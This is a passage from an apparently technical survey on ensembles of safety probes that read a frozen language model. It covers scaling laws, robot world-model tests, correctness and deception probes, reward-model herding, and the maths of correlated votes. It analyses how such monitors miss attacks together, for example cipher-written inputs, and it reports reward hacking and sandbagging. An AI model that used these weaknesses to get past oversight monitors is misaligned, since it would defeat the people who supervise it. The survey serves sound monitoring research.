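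Making a single network larger improves predictions on much the same images as using an ensemble does. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of nearly equal performance. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones, about what they would expect from two ensembles or two single networks of matched performance. High variance among an ensemble's members on an image therefore suggests that a larger network would handle that image better.

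Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, developed a mathematical account of this pattern. They studied random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer that never trains. Each of the D hidden units has random weights ωᵢ and computes a feature φ(ωᵢ, x) of the input, such as max(0, ωᵢ·x). Training adjusts only the weights θᵢ that combine the features into a prediction:

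h(x) = (1/√D) Σ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

When there are more features than training examples, many values of θ fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. In the linear probes, all the variance across seeds came from the part of the random initial weights that training left unchanged. Starting θ at zero removes that source of variance, so ensemble members disagree only because their random features differ.

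The case of one training example with the label 1 shows what happens as the network gets wider. The prediction for a new input is then

h(new) = Σ φ(ωᵢ, new) φ(ωᵢ, train) / Σ φ(ωᵢ, train)²

Suppose each random feature is one of two equally likely types. The first type equals 1 on both inputs. The second equals 2 on the training example and 8 on the new input. A model with two features predicts 1 if both are of the first type, 4 if both are of the second, and (1 + 16)/(1 + 4) = 3.4 if it has one of each. As the number of features grows, the average of the products approaches 8.5 and the average of the squares approaches 2.5, so every seed of an infinitely wide model predicts 3.4.

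For any number of training examples, the prediction of a finite model is the infinitely wide model's prediction plus a random error. The error comes from the part of the new input's features that the features of the training examples do not determine. Dern and colleagues present a theorem that this error averages to zero across seeds under mild assumptions. An infinite ensemble would then make exactly the same prediction as one infinitely wide model, and it would follow that

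variance across seeds at x = average of (h(x) − h∞(x))²

where h∞ is the infinitely wide model. The variance is the expected squared change in the prediction if the developer replaced a member with an infinitely wide model.

The claim of exact equality seems too strong. The two-feature example appears to meet the theorem's assumptions, yet its members average ¼ × 1 + ½ × 3.4 + ¼ × 4 = 2.95, not 3.4. The discrepancy is negligible for wide models. With 200 features, the members average about 3.397, which is within about 0.003 of 3.4, while a typical member is off by about 0.07. In a simulation with six training examples, Dern and colleagues could see no difference between the average of 10,000 finite models and the infinitely wide one. The interpretation of the variance therefore still holds as a close approximation.

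Low variance therefore gives a gate little evidence about whether an answer is right. Ensemble members that closely match the infinitely wide model share its mistakes, and making them wider would not help because those mistakes come from the data and the type of features. High variance is more informative because it shows that the answer depends on which random features were drawn.

There is a special case in which the variance does measure ignorance. If the features follow a normal distribution, the variance equals

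r² × C / (D − N − 1)

where N is the number of training examples and C is a constant for the whole training set. The factor r² is the variance that a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model, would give the new input after seeing the training data. It is close to zero near the training examples and grows with distance from them. Even here, only the ranking of inputs is meaningful. With 1,000 training examples, going from 3,001 features to 5,001 halves the variance on every input, although the developer has learned nothing new. With the more realistic features max(0, ω·x), even the ranking becomes unreliable. In simulations, the ensemble variance and the Bayesian variance differed substantially across the range of inputs.

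The theory covers regression with squared loss, more features than training examples, and little or no penalty on large weights. Dern and colleagues proved that under a small penalty, the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model differ by at most an amount proportional to the penalty, but a strong penalty could make them differ more. The theory also assumes fixed features, while real networks learn their features during training. In an experiment on house prices, ensembles of ordinary networks performed about the same as single larger networks with as many parameters in total, so the pattern is not confined to fixed features. The theorems still don't cover a safety probe trained on logistic loss with substantial weight decay.

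### Visible and invisible error

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error its disagreement with other models can reveal. A language model predicts the next token, and its loss is lower the more probability it gives to the token that actually follows. Part of the loss is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss, which a better model could remove. For an ensemble,

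average reducible loss of the members = spread + reducible loss of the ensemble

The spread is the reduction in error from combining the members, here by averaging their log probabilities. It is zero when they all agree, and a developer can compute it from their predictions alone. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part of the error. The second term is invisible because it is the error left after the members' differences cancel out.

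They used web text from August 2026 to compare groups of similar public language models, including several families trained from independent seeds. For the seed ensembles, the visible part was about 5% to 15% of the reducible loss. In the Delphi family, it was 9.3% for models with 447 million parameters and 14.4% for models with 9.7 billion. These shares include a correction for the small number of seeds, so training many more would not raise them much.

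Both parts shrink as models grow, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a negative power. The exponents were between 0.08 and 0.20 for the spread and between 0.17 and 0.33 for the invisible part. The invisible part fell faster in all six series:

| Models | Exponent of spread (drop per tenfold growth) | Exponent of invisible error (drop per tenfold growth) | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
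|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.20 (37%) | 0.29 (48%) | 19% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.16 (31%) | 0.24 (43%) | 17% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.15 (30%) | 0.26 (45%) | 19% |
| Qwen, pairs from two generations | 0.12 (24%) | 0.28 (47%) | 33% |
| Delphi | 0.20 (37%) | 0.33 (53%) | 20% |
| Small character-level models | 0.08 (17%) | 0.17 (32%) | 13% |

Ensemble disagreement captures a growing share of the error as models get larger, but it is still projected to miss at least two thirds of the error at a trillion parameters. This trend depends on an estimate of how much of the loss is unavoidable. If that estimate were zero, the share would shrink with size in all four public model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues checked. Zero is implausible for ordinary text, so it is fairly certain that the share grows with size, but the rate of growth is uncertain.

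Their most encouraging result came from testing which measure best predicted the reducible loss at each position in a text, which they estimated using a stronger model. In the largest Qwen pair, spread explained 54% of the variation, while a single model's entropy explained 10%. Spread also beat entropy in the largest Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi models, by smaller margins. A linear probe on the model's hidden state, trained on only 1,152 positions, did worse than either. For the small character-level models, entropy was better than spread at every size.

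This looks like the opposite of what Xia and Bouganis found for images, but the difference between the tasks probably matters. Even a perfect model is often uncertain about the next word, so high entropy may reflect an open-ended sentence rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. Measuring disagreement between models filters out much of that randomness. In an image set with clear categories, there is less to filter out, and entropy is already a good warning sign. Safety classification should resemble the image task when the policy is clear, and the language task when the same words could come from a defender or an attacker.

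Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also disagree with Abe and colleagues about whether one larger model can replace an ensemble. Their scaling laws imply that, for a fixed budget, an ensemble eventually outperforms a single larger model, but the larger model still did better in most of their measurements on ordinary text. Two Pythia models would each need at least about 3 trillion parameters to outperform one model twice the size trained on the same data. Ensembles did better on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, where the spread could be several times higher.

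There is a further tension with the theory of random features, because Dern and colleagues interpret variance as the effect of more capacity, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute much of the *invisible* error to a lack of capacity. Both can be right because extra capacity has different effects in the models they describe. A random-feature model with more features than examples already fits its training data, and extra width mainly averages out the randomness in its features. A language model has far more text than it can fit, so a larger one can learn patterns that none of the smaller ones could represent. A probe can have both problems, since it may fit its training data perfectly and still be too simple for the rule it should learn. Both accounts imply that disagreement among ensemble members can't expose an error in their shared average.

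### The effect of shared training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so developers sometimes train one model part of the way and then branch it. The copies continue separately with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their small character-level models and compared the spread with that of fully independent runs. The share of spread lost was approximately

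0.857 × f^0.445

where f is the fraction of training that the members share. Branching halfway loses about 63% of the spread. Extrapolating to a branch with only a tenth of training left gives a loss of about 82%. This puts numbers on what Fort and colleagues had seen in 2019, when networks from a single training run made similar predictions.

The spread was smaller still when the shared model was frozen. LoRA adapts a model by keeping its original weights fixed and training only small matrices added to them. Among models that started from the same late checkpoint, pairs trained with LoRA had between a quarter and a half of the spread of pairs that updated all their weights. The two kinds of pair also used different optimiser settings, so freezing may not account for the whole difference.

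Among independent runs, changing the order of the training data as well as the starting weights increased the spread by only about 4% on average. Rewarding disagreement during training more than doubled the spread of late-branched pairs, but it made the individual members worse by almost as much as the ensemble gained. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, had already found that such rewards harm ensembles of large image classifiers.

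None of these experiments used safety probes, so applying them to a probe ensemble is an inference. Probes on one language model share even more than the LoRA pairs did, because nothing inside the language model differs between them. The branching formula can't estimate the effect here, because it fails when the members share all their training. It would predict a loss of 86%, but identical models have no spread at all. Probes fit neither case, because each still trains its own weights. Still, it seems clear that probes on one language model should disagree less than probes that each read a separately trained one, especially on inputs that the shared model represents badly.

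Like image classifiers trained from different seeds, non-linear probes trained from different seeds are independent networks that can find different solutions from the same input. Their disagreement may well reveal doubt about how to interpret the activations. But pixels contain all the information in the picture, while activations contain only what the language model has kept from the prompt. If the model produces the same activations for an attack written in cipher as for harmless gibberish, every probe receives the same vector for both, and no probe can tell them apart, whatever its seed.

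## Do classifiers that share one frozen model disagree when conditions change?

Small networks that share one frozen model can agree more closely as their errors grow. In the clearest example, a simulated robot task, errors nearly tripled and disagreement fell by about a quarter when the floor became slippery. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on safety probes. The nearest evidence from text comes from probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct, and from the reward models used to train language models.

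### A slippery floor

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested an ensemble on a world model, a network that predicts what a robot will see after it acts. A frozen image encoder turns each camera frame into a set of vectors. A small predictor takes the vectors from three successive frames and the robot's position, velocity and actions, and predicts the vectors for the next frame. In a safety gate, the language model corresponds to the encoder and the probe to the predictor, although the predictor outputs vectors for a whole frame and the probe outputs a single score.

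In the simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a floor. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors with the same architecture on different random samples of the training data, and measured disagreement as the spread of their predictions. Errors in vectors are hard to interpret, so they also trained a small network to estimate the block's position from the vectors. The physical error is the distance in pixels between the estimated and true positions. For each change in conditions, they ran 200 pairs of simulations with the same starting state and actions within each pair, but changed the conditions partway through only one of the two runs.

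Disagreement among the predictors was useful while conditions stayed familiar. One step ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and physical error was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was still 0.41 among steps in which the block moved equally far, so disagreement didn't just reflect fast movement. The correlation fell to 0.22 at 15 steps, where the predictors had to work from their own earlier predictions, as they do when a robot plans ahead.

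The table shows what happened one step ahead when conditions changed. Each figure is a multiple of the value in the unchanged run.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the moment it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Different lighting | no real change | × 1.13 |

The shove could not affect disagreement at first, because the predictors had not yet received a frame showing it. Two steps later, they had received frames showing the displaced block, and disagreement fell to 0.74 of its usual level. The lighting change raised disagreement more than any change to the physics did. Khan and Šiljak also set an alarm threshold that 5% of unchanged runs exceeded. Only 2% of slippery-floor runs and 3% of runs with a shove exceeded it.

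Disagreement usually rose when the block moved more. The block moved almost twice as far as normal on the slippery floor, so the extra motion should have raised disagreement, but disagreement fell. The fall became stronger when Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with equal motion.

### Information that no member uses

A frozen model can discard the information that a probe needs, as in the example of an attack written in cipher. In the robot task, much of the information survived, but the predictors did not use it. A small classifier given the same vectors as the predictors could tell the slippery floor from the normal one with a ROC-AUC of 0.77.

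To find out what information the predictors used, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all information about the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictions therefore depended on the earlier frames, but barely on how the block moved between them.

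The training data may explain why the predictors agreed. Friction never varied in them, and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the next action almost determined the next frame. The predictors did not need to learn to use the block's motion. That motion became important on the slippery floor, but none of the three used it, so it could not make their predictions differ. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because different starting weights cannot restore a distinction that no member makes, but they have not yet tested this.

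They describe the lighting change as covariate shift and the slippery floor as concept shift, since the same frame and action now lead to a different result. The division is not perfectly clean, because the slippery floor was partly visible in the inputs. Still, the pattern resembles the three-dimensional example of a linear probe, in which probes disagreed about a benign request in an unfamiliar format but agreed about a harmful request made of familiar features. A safety probe would be in the same position as these predictors if the only sign of an attack were one that had never helped it predict the training labels.

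The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to seed ensembles. It had only three members, although every pair led to the same conclusions. They were also undertrained, with about 5% of the published model's training steps and more than twice its error, but the published model did not use the block's motion either. The members differed in their training data, which should make them disagree more than probes that differ only in their seed, so a pure seed ensemble would probably have done no better. The largest weakness is the task, since predicting the motion of one block is very different from classifying text. A language model's training data are also far more varied than a simulation with a single level of friction.

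### Unfamiliar inputs under the same rules

Disagreement can also stop tracking errors when the rules stay the same. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied five predictors that started from different seeds and shared a frozen image encoder, an arrangement closer to a seed ensemble. The task was to predict the movements of a simulated running robot. When the robot's actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement ranked the errors with a correlation of 0.678. When the actions were random, which took the robot away from the situations in the training data, the correlation was 0.027, too small to distinguish from zero. (These are errors in the vectors, not in physical units.)

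The predictors disagreed more when the lighting changed, which is enough for an alarm that flags unfamiliar inputs. Using disagreement to decide when to abstain also requires it to indicate which of those inputs the predictors will get wrong, and in Vakalis's test it contained almost no information about that.

Vakalis got better results with world models that did not share a frozen encoder. In two other model families, disagreement among three separately trained models had rank correlations with error of 0.78 and 0.42. But those figures combine familiar and unfamiliar situations, so they do not isolate the effect of sharing an encoder.

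Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared shared and separate models more directly, using a world model of a four-legged robot. One ensemble had five small output networks on a common trunk, so that 89% of each member's parameters were shared, and the other had five separate models. For predictions one step ahead, the shared ensemble's mean squared error was 7.6 times what the spread among its members implied, compared with 2.6 times for the separate ensemble. The comparison used only four test trajectories, and the separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

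On the published version of this model, which also has a shared trunk, disagreement still ranked errors very well, with a correlation of 0.90 over a hundred steps. The main defect was that the spread was too small. A gate could correct for this by setting its threshold on labelled examples if the correction stayed the same, but in Singh's tests the spread needed to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 42 times larger over 368 steps. These results all come from one robot walking on flat ground, so the high correlation does not show that disagreement would still rank errors well on a slippery floor.

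A model may also treat an unfamiliar situation as a familiar one. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), imagined sequences of states drifted towards regions that the training data covered well, where disagreement shrank even as the predictions moved further from reality. Khan and Šiljak did not find this in their model, where disagreement kept growing over 50 steps. A probe does not feed its output back into itself, so it cannot drift this way, but a language model might still represent a new kind of attack much as it represents an ordinary request.

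### Probes that predict wrong answers

The largest test of probes under changing conditions concerns correctness rather than safety. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was right. Their test suite, ProbeDrift, covers question answering and document summarisation, with five degrees of shift. The evaluation data and the number of training examples (1,800) stay the same throughout, while the training data become less like the evaluation data as the shift increases.

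They scored each probe by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one rejects the answers in order from most to least uncertain and records the average correctness of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is large if the wrong answers go first. The ratio compares it with the areas for random and perfect rejection:

PRR = (AUC of the probe − AUC of random order) / (AUC of perfect order − AUC of random order)

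A perfect order scores 1, a random one 0, and a probe that tends to reject the right answers first scores below 0. Suppose that two of four answers are right. If the wrong ones go first, the share of right answers among those that remain is 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.792. In random order the average is 0.5. A probe that rejects a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one produces 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1, for an average of 0.667. Its PRR is 0.167/0.292, or about 0.57. (This uses the average of four points in place of the area.)

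The table gives results for the main probe, a small neural network on activations from the middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The last row is a baseline that needs no training and uses the probability that the language model assigns to its own answer.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, short answers | Gemma 2 9B, short answers | Llama, long answers | Gemma, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
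| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sequence probability, no training | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the probe beat the baseline only for Llama, and only when its training data came from the same dataset. Stacey and colleagues tested ten other trained or partly trained methods, and only one beat the baseline on short answers under any shift, scoring 0.59 against 0.57 in the mildest case. On long answers, the probes' PRR was close to zero under shift, though this depends partly on how one measures correctness. When a language model judged the answers, the Llama probe's PRR was higher, at 0.14 in three of the four shifted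 settings. Stacey and colleagues also propose a method that relies more on sequence probability as inputs become less familiar.

The probes seem to fail for much the same reason as the robot's predictors. When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested linear probes on each dataset separately, the probes could still predict correctness, so the activations contained the necessary information. But the relation between the activations and correctness changed from one dataset to another, so a probe trained on a different dataset had learned the wrong relation.

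Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that raw hidden states were hard to beat on familiar data, but that structured and compressed features held up better when the data shifted. The members of a seed ensemble all use the same features, so a poor choice of features affects them all.

### What happens to the seeds

Stacey and colleagues used one seed for their main results but repeated some of them with five. On a set of science questions answered by Llama, the mean PRR and its standard deviation across seeds were:

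| Probe | Same dataset | Several other datasets, both tasks | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |
| Final layer | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

After the data shifted, PRR varied more between seeds, about three times as much for the middle layer and six times as much for the final layer. PRR depends only on the order in which a probe ranks the answers, so seeds with different PRRs must rank some answers differently. The probes therefore disagreed about individual inputs, which is more encouraging for seed ensembles than the slippery floor example. As with the Gemini probes, though, nobody reported whether they disagreed most about the answers they ranked badly.

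Most of the drop in performance was shared across seeds. For the middle layer, the mean PRR fell by 0.33 between the first and last columns, more than three times the standard deviation across seeds in the last column. A developer could not have seen this drop from the standard deviation alone. Computing PRR also requires knowing which answers are right, so a gate could not use the growing variation in the table as a signal on live traffic. Averaging the probes' scores might recover some of the loss, but Stacey and colleagues did not test deep ensembles.

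### Safety probes on new data

Safety probes have similar trouble with new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes that detect harmful requests. The probes ranked requests about as well on a descendant of the model they were trained on. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. If the probes learned from the training data to react to alarming words, probes trained on the same data from other seeds probably did too, and an ensemble could flag those benign prompts unanimously.

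Deception probes can fail more completely. On five open language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, linear probes were each trained to tell honest dialogues from deceptive ones in one of three datasets: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The mean ROC-AUC was about 0.9 on new dialogues from the same dataset, but 0.468 on the other two datasets, slightly worse than chance. Probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The role-play data was free conversation and the sandbagging data was multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned a stylistic cue for deception that was reversed in the new format.

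This reversal happened on all five language models. Probes on different models have much less in common than probes trained from different seeds on one model, yet the same training dialogues led them all to err in the same direction. These probes were logistic regressions, which, with the usual penalty, converge to the same solution whatever the seed. A seed ensemble trained this way to convergence on any one model would have agreed unanimously on an equally wrong ranking.

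### Reward models and herding

Developers who train language models on human preferences encountered the problem of shared errors earlier. A reward model scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring answers. During training, its answers become less like those in the reward model's training data, and it may learn to produce some that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking.

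Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent reward hacking. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when one reward model was used to pick the best of several new answers, models with other pretraining seeds scored its picks much lower, while those with the same pretraining seed were more likely to overrate them too.

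In a summarisation test, Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries generated by a language model. They then counted how often a larger reward model scored the pick above an ordinary summary from the same language model.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90% |

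Varying only the fine-tuning seed produced less than half of the gain. The pretraining seed also determined which text each model saw, so the advantage does not come from starting weights alone. Safety probes are more like the models in the middle row, but they share even more because the language model they read stays frozen.

Using different pretraining seeds did not remove the shared errors either. An assistant trained against such an ensemble wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. On one summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. On another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave these changes higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary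 between good and bad answers, but that all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, later used the remaining disagreement to limit how far training changed a model. They trained ten reward models on the same data, all based on one small Gemma model. The ten gave widely different scores even to a plain answer about who created Superman. The researchers then trained 80 copies of GPT-2 in the ordinary way and 80 with a rule that held the model closer to its original behaviour wherever the reward models disagreed. The estimated risk of ending up worse than the original model was 29% with ordinary training and 5% with the rule, while average quality was about the same.

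The rule helped because some of the error differed between reward models. The theory behind it makes the stronger assumption that their scores scatter randomly around the true reward, which rules out an error that they all make. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias converges on the behaviour that its biased average favours. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes that disagreement alone cannot rank errors that every judge endorses.

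### Measured and inferred links

Measurements of probes support some of the links between these studies and a safety gate. Probes for harmful requests and for deception do worse on new kinds of data, and probes for wrong answers vary more between seeds as the data change. The Gemini probes also varied between seeds on a safety task once the data changed.

Other parts of the argument are inferences. Only the robot studies compared disagreement with error for each prediction in networks that shared a frozen encoder. The way safety probes learn implies that they would also agree after a change in what counts as harmful, but no experiment here tested this. The reward-model studies measured shared errors in text, under a kind of pressure that attackers might also apply to a gate, but they do not show how many of a safety probe's errors would recur in probes trained from other seeds.

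*SIFT* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It averaged four seeds of a detector that reads a language model's hidden states to check whether the model's written reasoning was faithful to how it reached its answer. Averaging raised the detector's overall score from 0.66 to 0.70. But the detector had to decide every case, so the result does not show whether the seeds disagreed on the cases it got wrong.

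## How much is a unanimous vote worth?

A unanimous vote by five probes may be worth little more than one probe's vote, because probes that differ only in their seed can miss the same inputs. The strongest evidence for using disagreement concerns whole batches, where disagreement between models can sometimes be used to estimate their accuracy on thousands of new inputs without labels. But that estimate can be exactly right even if the probes all miss the same attacks.

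### Five votes on one input

Suppose each of five probes misses 10% of harmful requests. If their errors were independent, all five would miss a harmful request with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Real requests differ in difficulty, though. Let θ be the share of all possible seeds that would miss a particular request. A developer draws the seeds independently, so each probe misses that request with probability θ, and all five miss it with probability θ⁵. The errors are correlated across requests because θ varies, for example if it is near 0 for most requests and near 1 for a few. With p for the average of θ, the correlation between two probes' errors is

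ρ = variance of θ / (p(1 − p))

If two probes each miss a request with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). At p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, this is 0.01 + 0.081 = 0.091, so when one probe misses a request, the other also misses it 91% of the time.

Going beyond pairs takes an assumption about how θ is distributed. The beta-binomial model uses the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this model, if the first i probes have all missed a request, the next one misses it with probability

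(p(1 − ρ) + iρ) / (1 − ρ + iρ)

For five probes at ρ = 0.9, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.91, 0.953, 0.968 and 0.976. Their product is 0.082, so 8.2% of harmful requests get past all five probes, about 8,000 times as many as if their errors were independent. The choice of the beta distribution matters little here, since any distribution of θ with the same p and ρ gives between 6.9% and 9.1%.

The strength of a unanimous "benign" verdict as evidence against harm also depends on ρ. Suppose the probes wrongly flag 10% of benign requests, with the same correlation. One probe's "benign" verdict is nine times as likely for a benign request as for a harmful one (90% against 10%), so it divides the odds of harm by nine. Five independent "benign" verdicts would divide the odds by 9⁵, or 59,049, but at ρ = 0.9 five verdicts divide them by only 10.8.

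| Correlation ρ | All five miss a harmful request | Split votes | Unanimous "benign" divides the odds of harm by | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 41% | 59,049 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 35% | 1,055 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 19% | 32 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 8.2% | 3.7% | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 9 | 1 |

The last column comes from the variance of an average. If each of K votes has variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance v(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

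n = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Ten probes at ρ = 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent votes (10/9.1). Adding more probes hardly helps, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.11 here. The formula describes the noise in an average, so it is only a rough guide to how often all the probes are wrong together. For example, five probes at ρ = 0.1 count as about 3.6, but all five miss a request more than twice as often as 3.6 independent probes would.

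### Estimating the correlation

There seems to be no published figure for ρ among safety probes, so 0.9 is only illustrative. A developer can estimate ρ by running the probes on labelled harmful requests kept out of training, at the thresholds the gate will use. If two probes each miss 100 of 1,000 requests and share 91 of those misses, ρ is (0.091 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.9. With more than two probes, the developer averages ρ over all pairs. Benign requests need their own estimate, because the probes may make quite different errors on them.

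The precision of the estimate of ρ depends on the number of misses, which is often small. With 50 harmful requests, each probe misses about five, so one more or one fewer shared miss changes the estimate by 0.22.

The estimate can also go out of date. Suppose ρ is 0.5 on familiar data, so all five probes miss 2.4% of harmful requests. Then a new kind of attack that every probe misses comes to make up 5% of harmful requests. Each probe's missed-harm rate rises from 10% to 14.5%, ρ rises to 0.66, and the share that all five miss triples to 7.3%. A shift could also lower ρ if it brought inputs on which the probes disagree. A developer can't tell which of these will happen from labelled examples collected before the shift.

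### When disagreement equals error

Seed disagreement has been a much better guide to error for whole batches. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data and counted how often the two gave a new image different labels. The disagreement rate was close to the classifiers' error rate, even though two classifiers that are each wrong on a share e of images could disagree on anything from none of them to a share of 2e. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that differed only in their starting weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. When only the order of the training data differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%.

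The explanation is calibration. For a two-class problem, let q be the share of all possible seeds that vote "harmful" on an input. Two random seeds disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). Now suppose the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that among all inputs with a given q, a share q really is harmful. Take 100 inputs with q = 0.2, of which 20 are harmful. A random seed misses 80% of the harmful ones, which is 16, and wrongly flags 20% of the 80 benign ones, which is also 16. Its error rate is 32%, exactly the disagreement rate of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8. Since this works for every value of q, it works for the whole batch. (With more classes, a weaker condition that averages over the classes is enough.)

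The equality also implies a value for ρ. In a two-class problem, two probes disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each probe is wrong on 10% of inputs and they disagree on 10%, both must be wrong on 5%, which makes ρ about 0.44 over all inputs. With the same error rate and ρ = 0.9, they would disagree on only 1.8%. A developer with labelled data can therefore quickly test whether the seeds differ enough by comparing the disagreement rate with the error rate.

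If an ensemble were calibrated, we would have much more reason to trust its unanimous votes. When every possible seed votes "benign" on an input, q is zero, and in a calibrated ensemble no such input is harmful. Five seeds can only approximate q. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.44, a unanimous verdict from five probes is still wrong 2.4% of the time, compared with 10% for one probe, but adding seeds would bring this error rate down towards zero. It is hard to know whether the ensemble is calibrated on the inputs that matter.

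Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that this makes the argument circular. The gap between error and disagreement is at most the calibration error, but measuring calibration error on new data requires labels, and with labels one could measure test error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Kirsch and Gal also showed that the disagreement rate is the error rate predicted from the ensemble's own outputs. For two classes it equals 1 − q² − (1 − q)², which is Abe and colleagues' measure U applied to vote shares. It therefore mixes real ambiguity with lack of knowledge, and a single calibrated network could supply the same estimate.

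Their experiments support the objection. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 images and on a set that adds downscaled ImageNet images from the same categories. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on the CIFAR-10 images, and it was worse overall on the expanded set. Still, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, which calibration alone doesn't explain.

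Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error for most pairs of styles, but not when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

### Agreement on the line

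A later method does not need disagreement to equal error. It needs agreement and accuracy to respond to a shift in the same way. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared many neural networks on familiar and shifted data. On many shifts, accuracy on the new data is close to a straight-line function of accuracy on the familiar data, after a transformation. They found that the agreement between pairs of networks then follows the same line:

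Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement) + b

The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A developer can measure agreement without labels, and so can find a and b from the second equation and use them in the first.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84.1% of familiar inputs and 72.6% of new ones, while another pair agrees on 93.3% and 84.1%. In probits, the first pair's agreement falls from 1.0 to 0.6 and the second's from 1.5 to 1.0, so the line through these two points has slope a = 0.8 and intercept b = −0.2. A model that is 90% accurate on familiar inputs has a probit of 1.28. The line maps this to 0.83, which is an accuracy of about 80% on new inputs.

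The models must vary in quality for this to work. Five equally good probes make ten pairs with nearly the same agreement, and points that close together can't determine a line.

### Random heads on a frozen model

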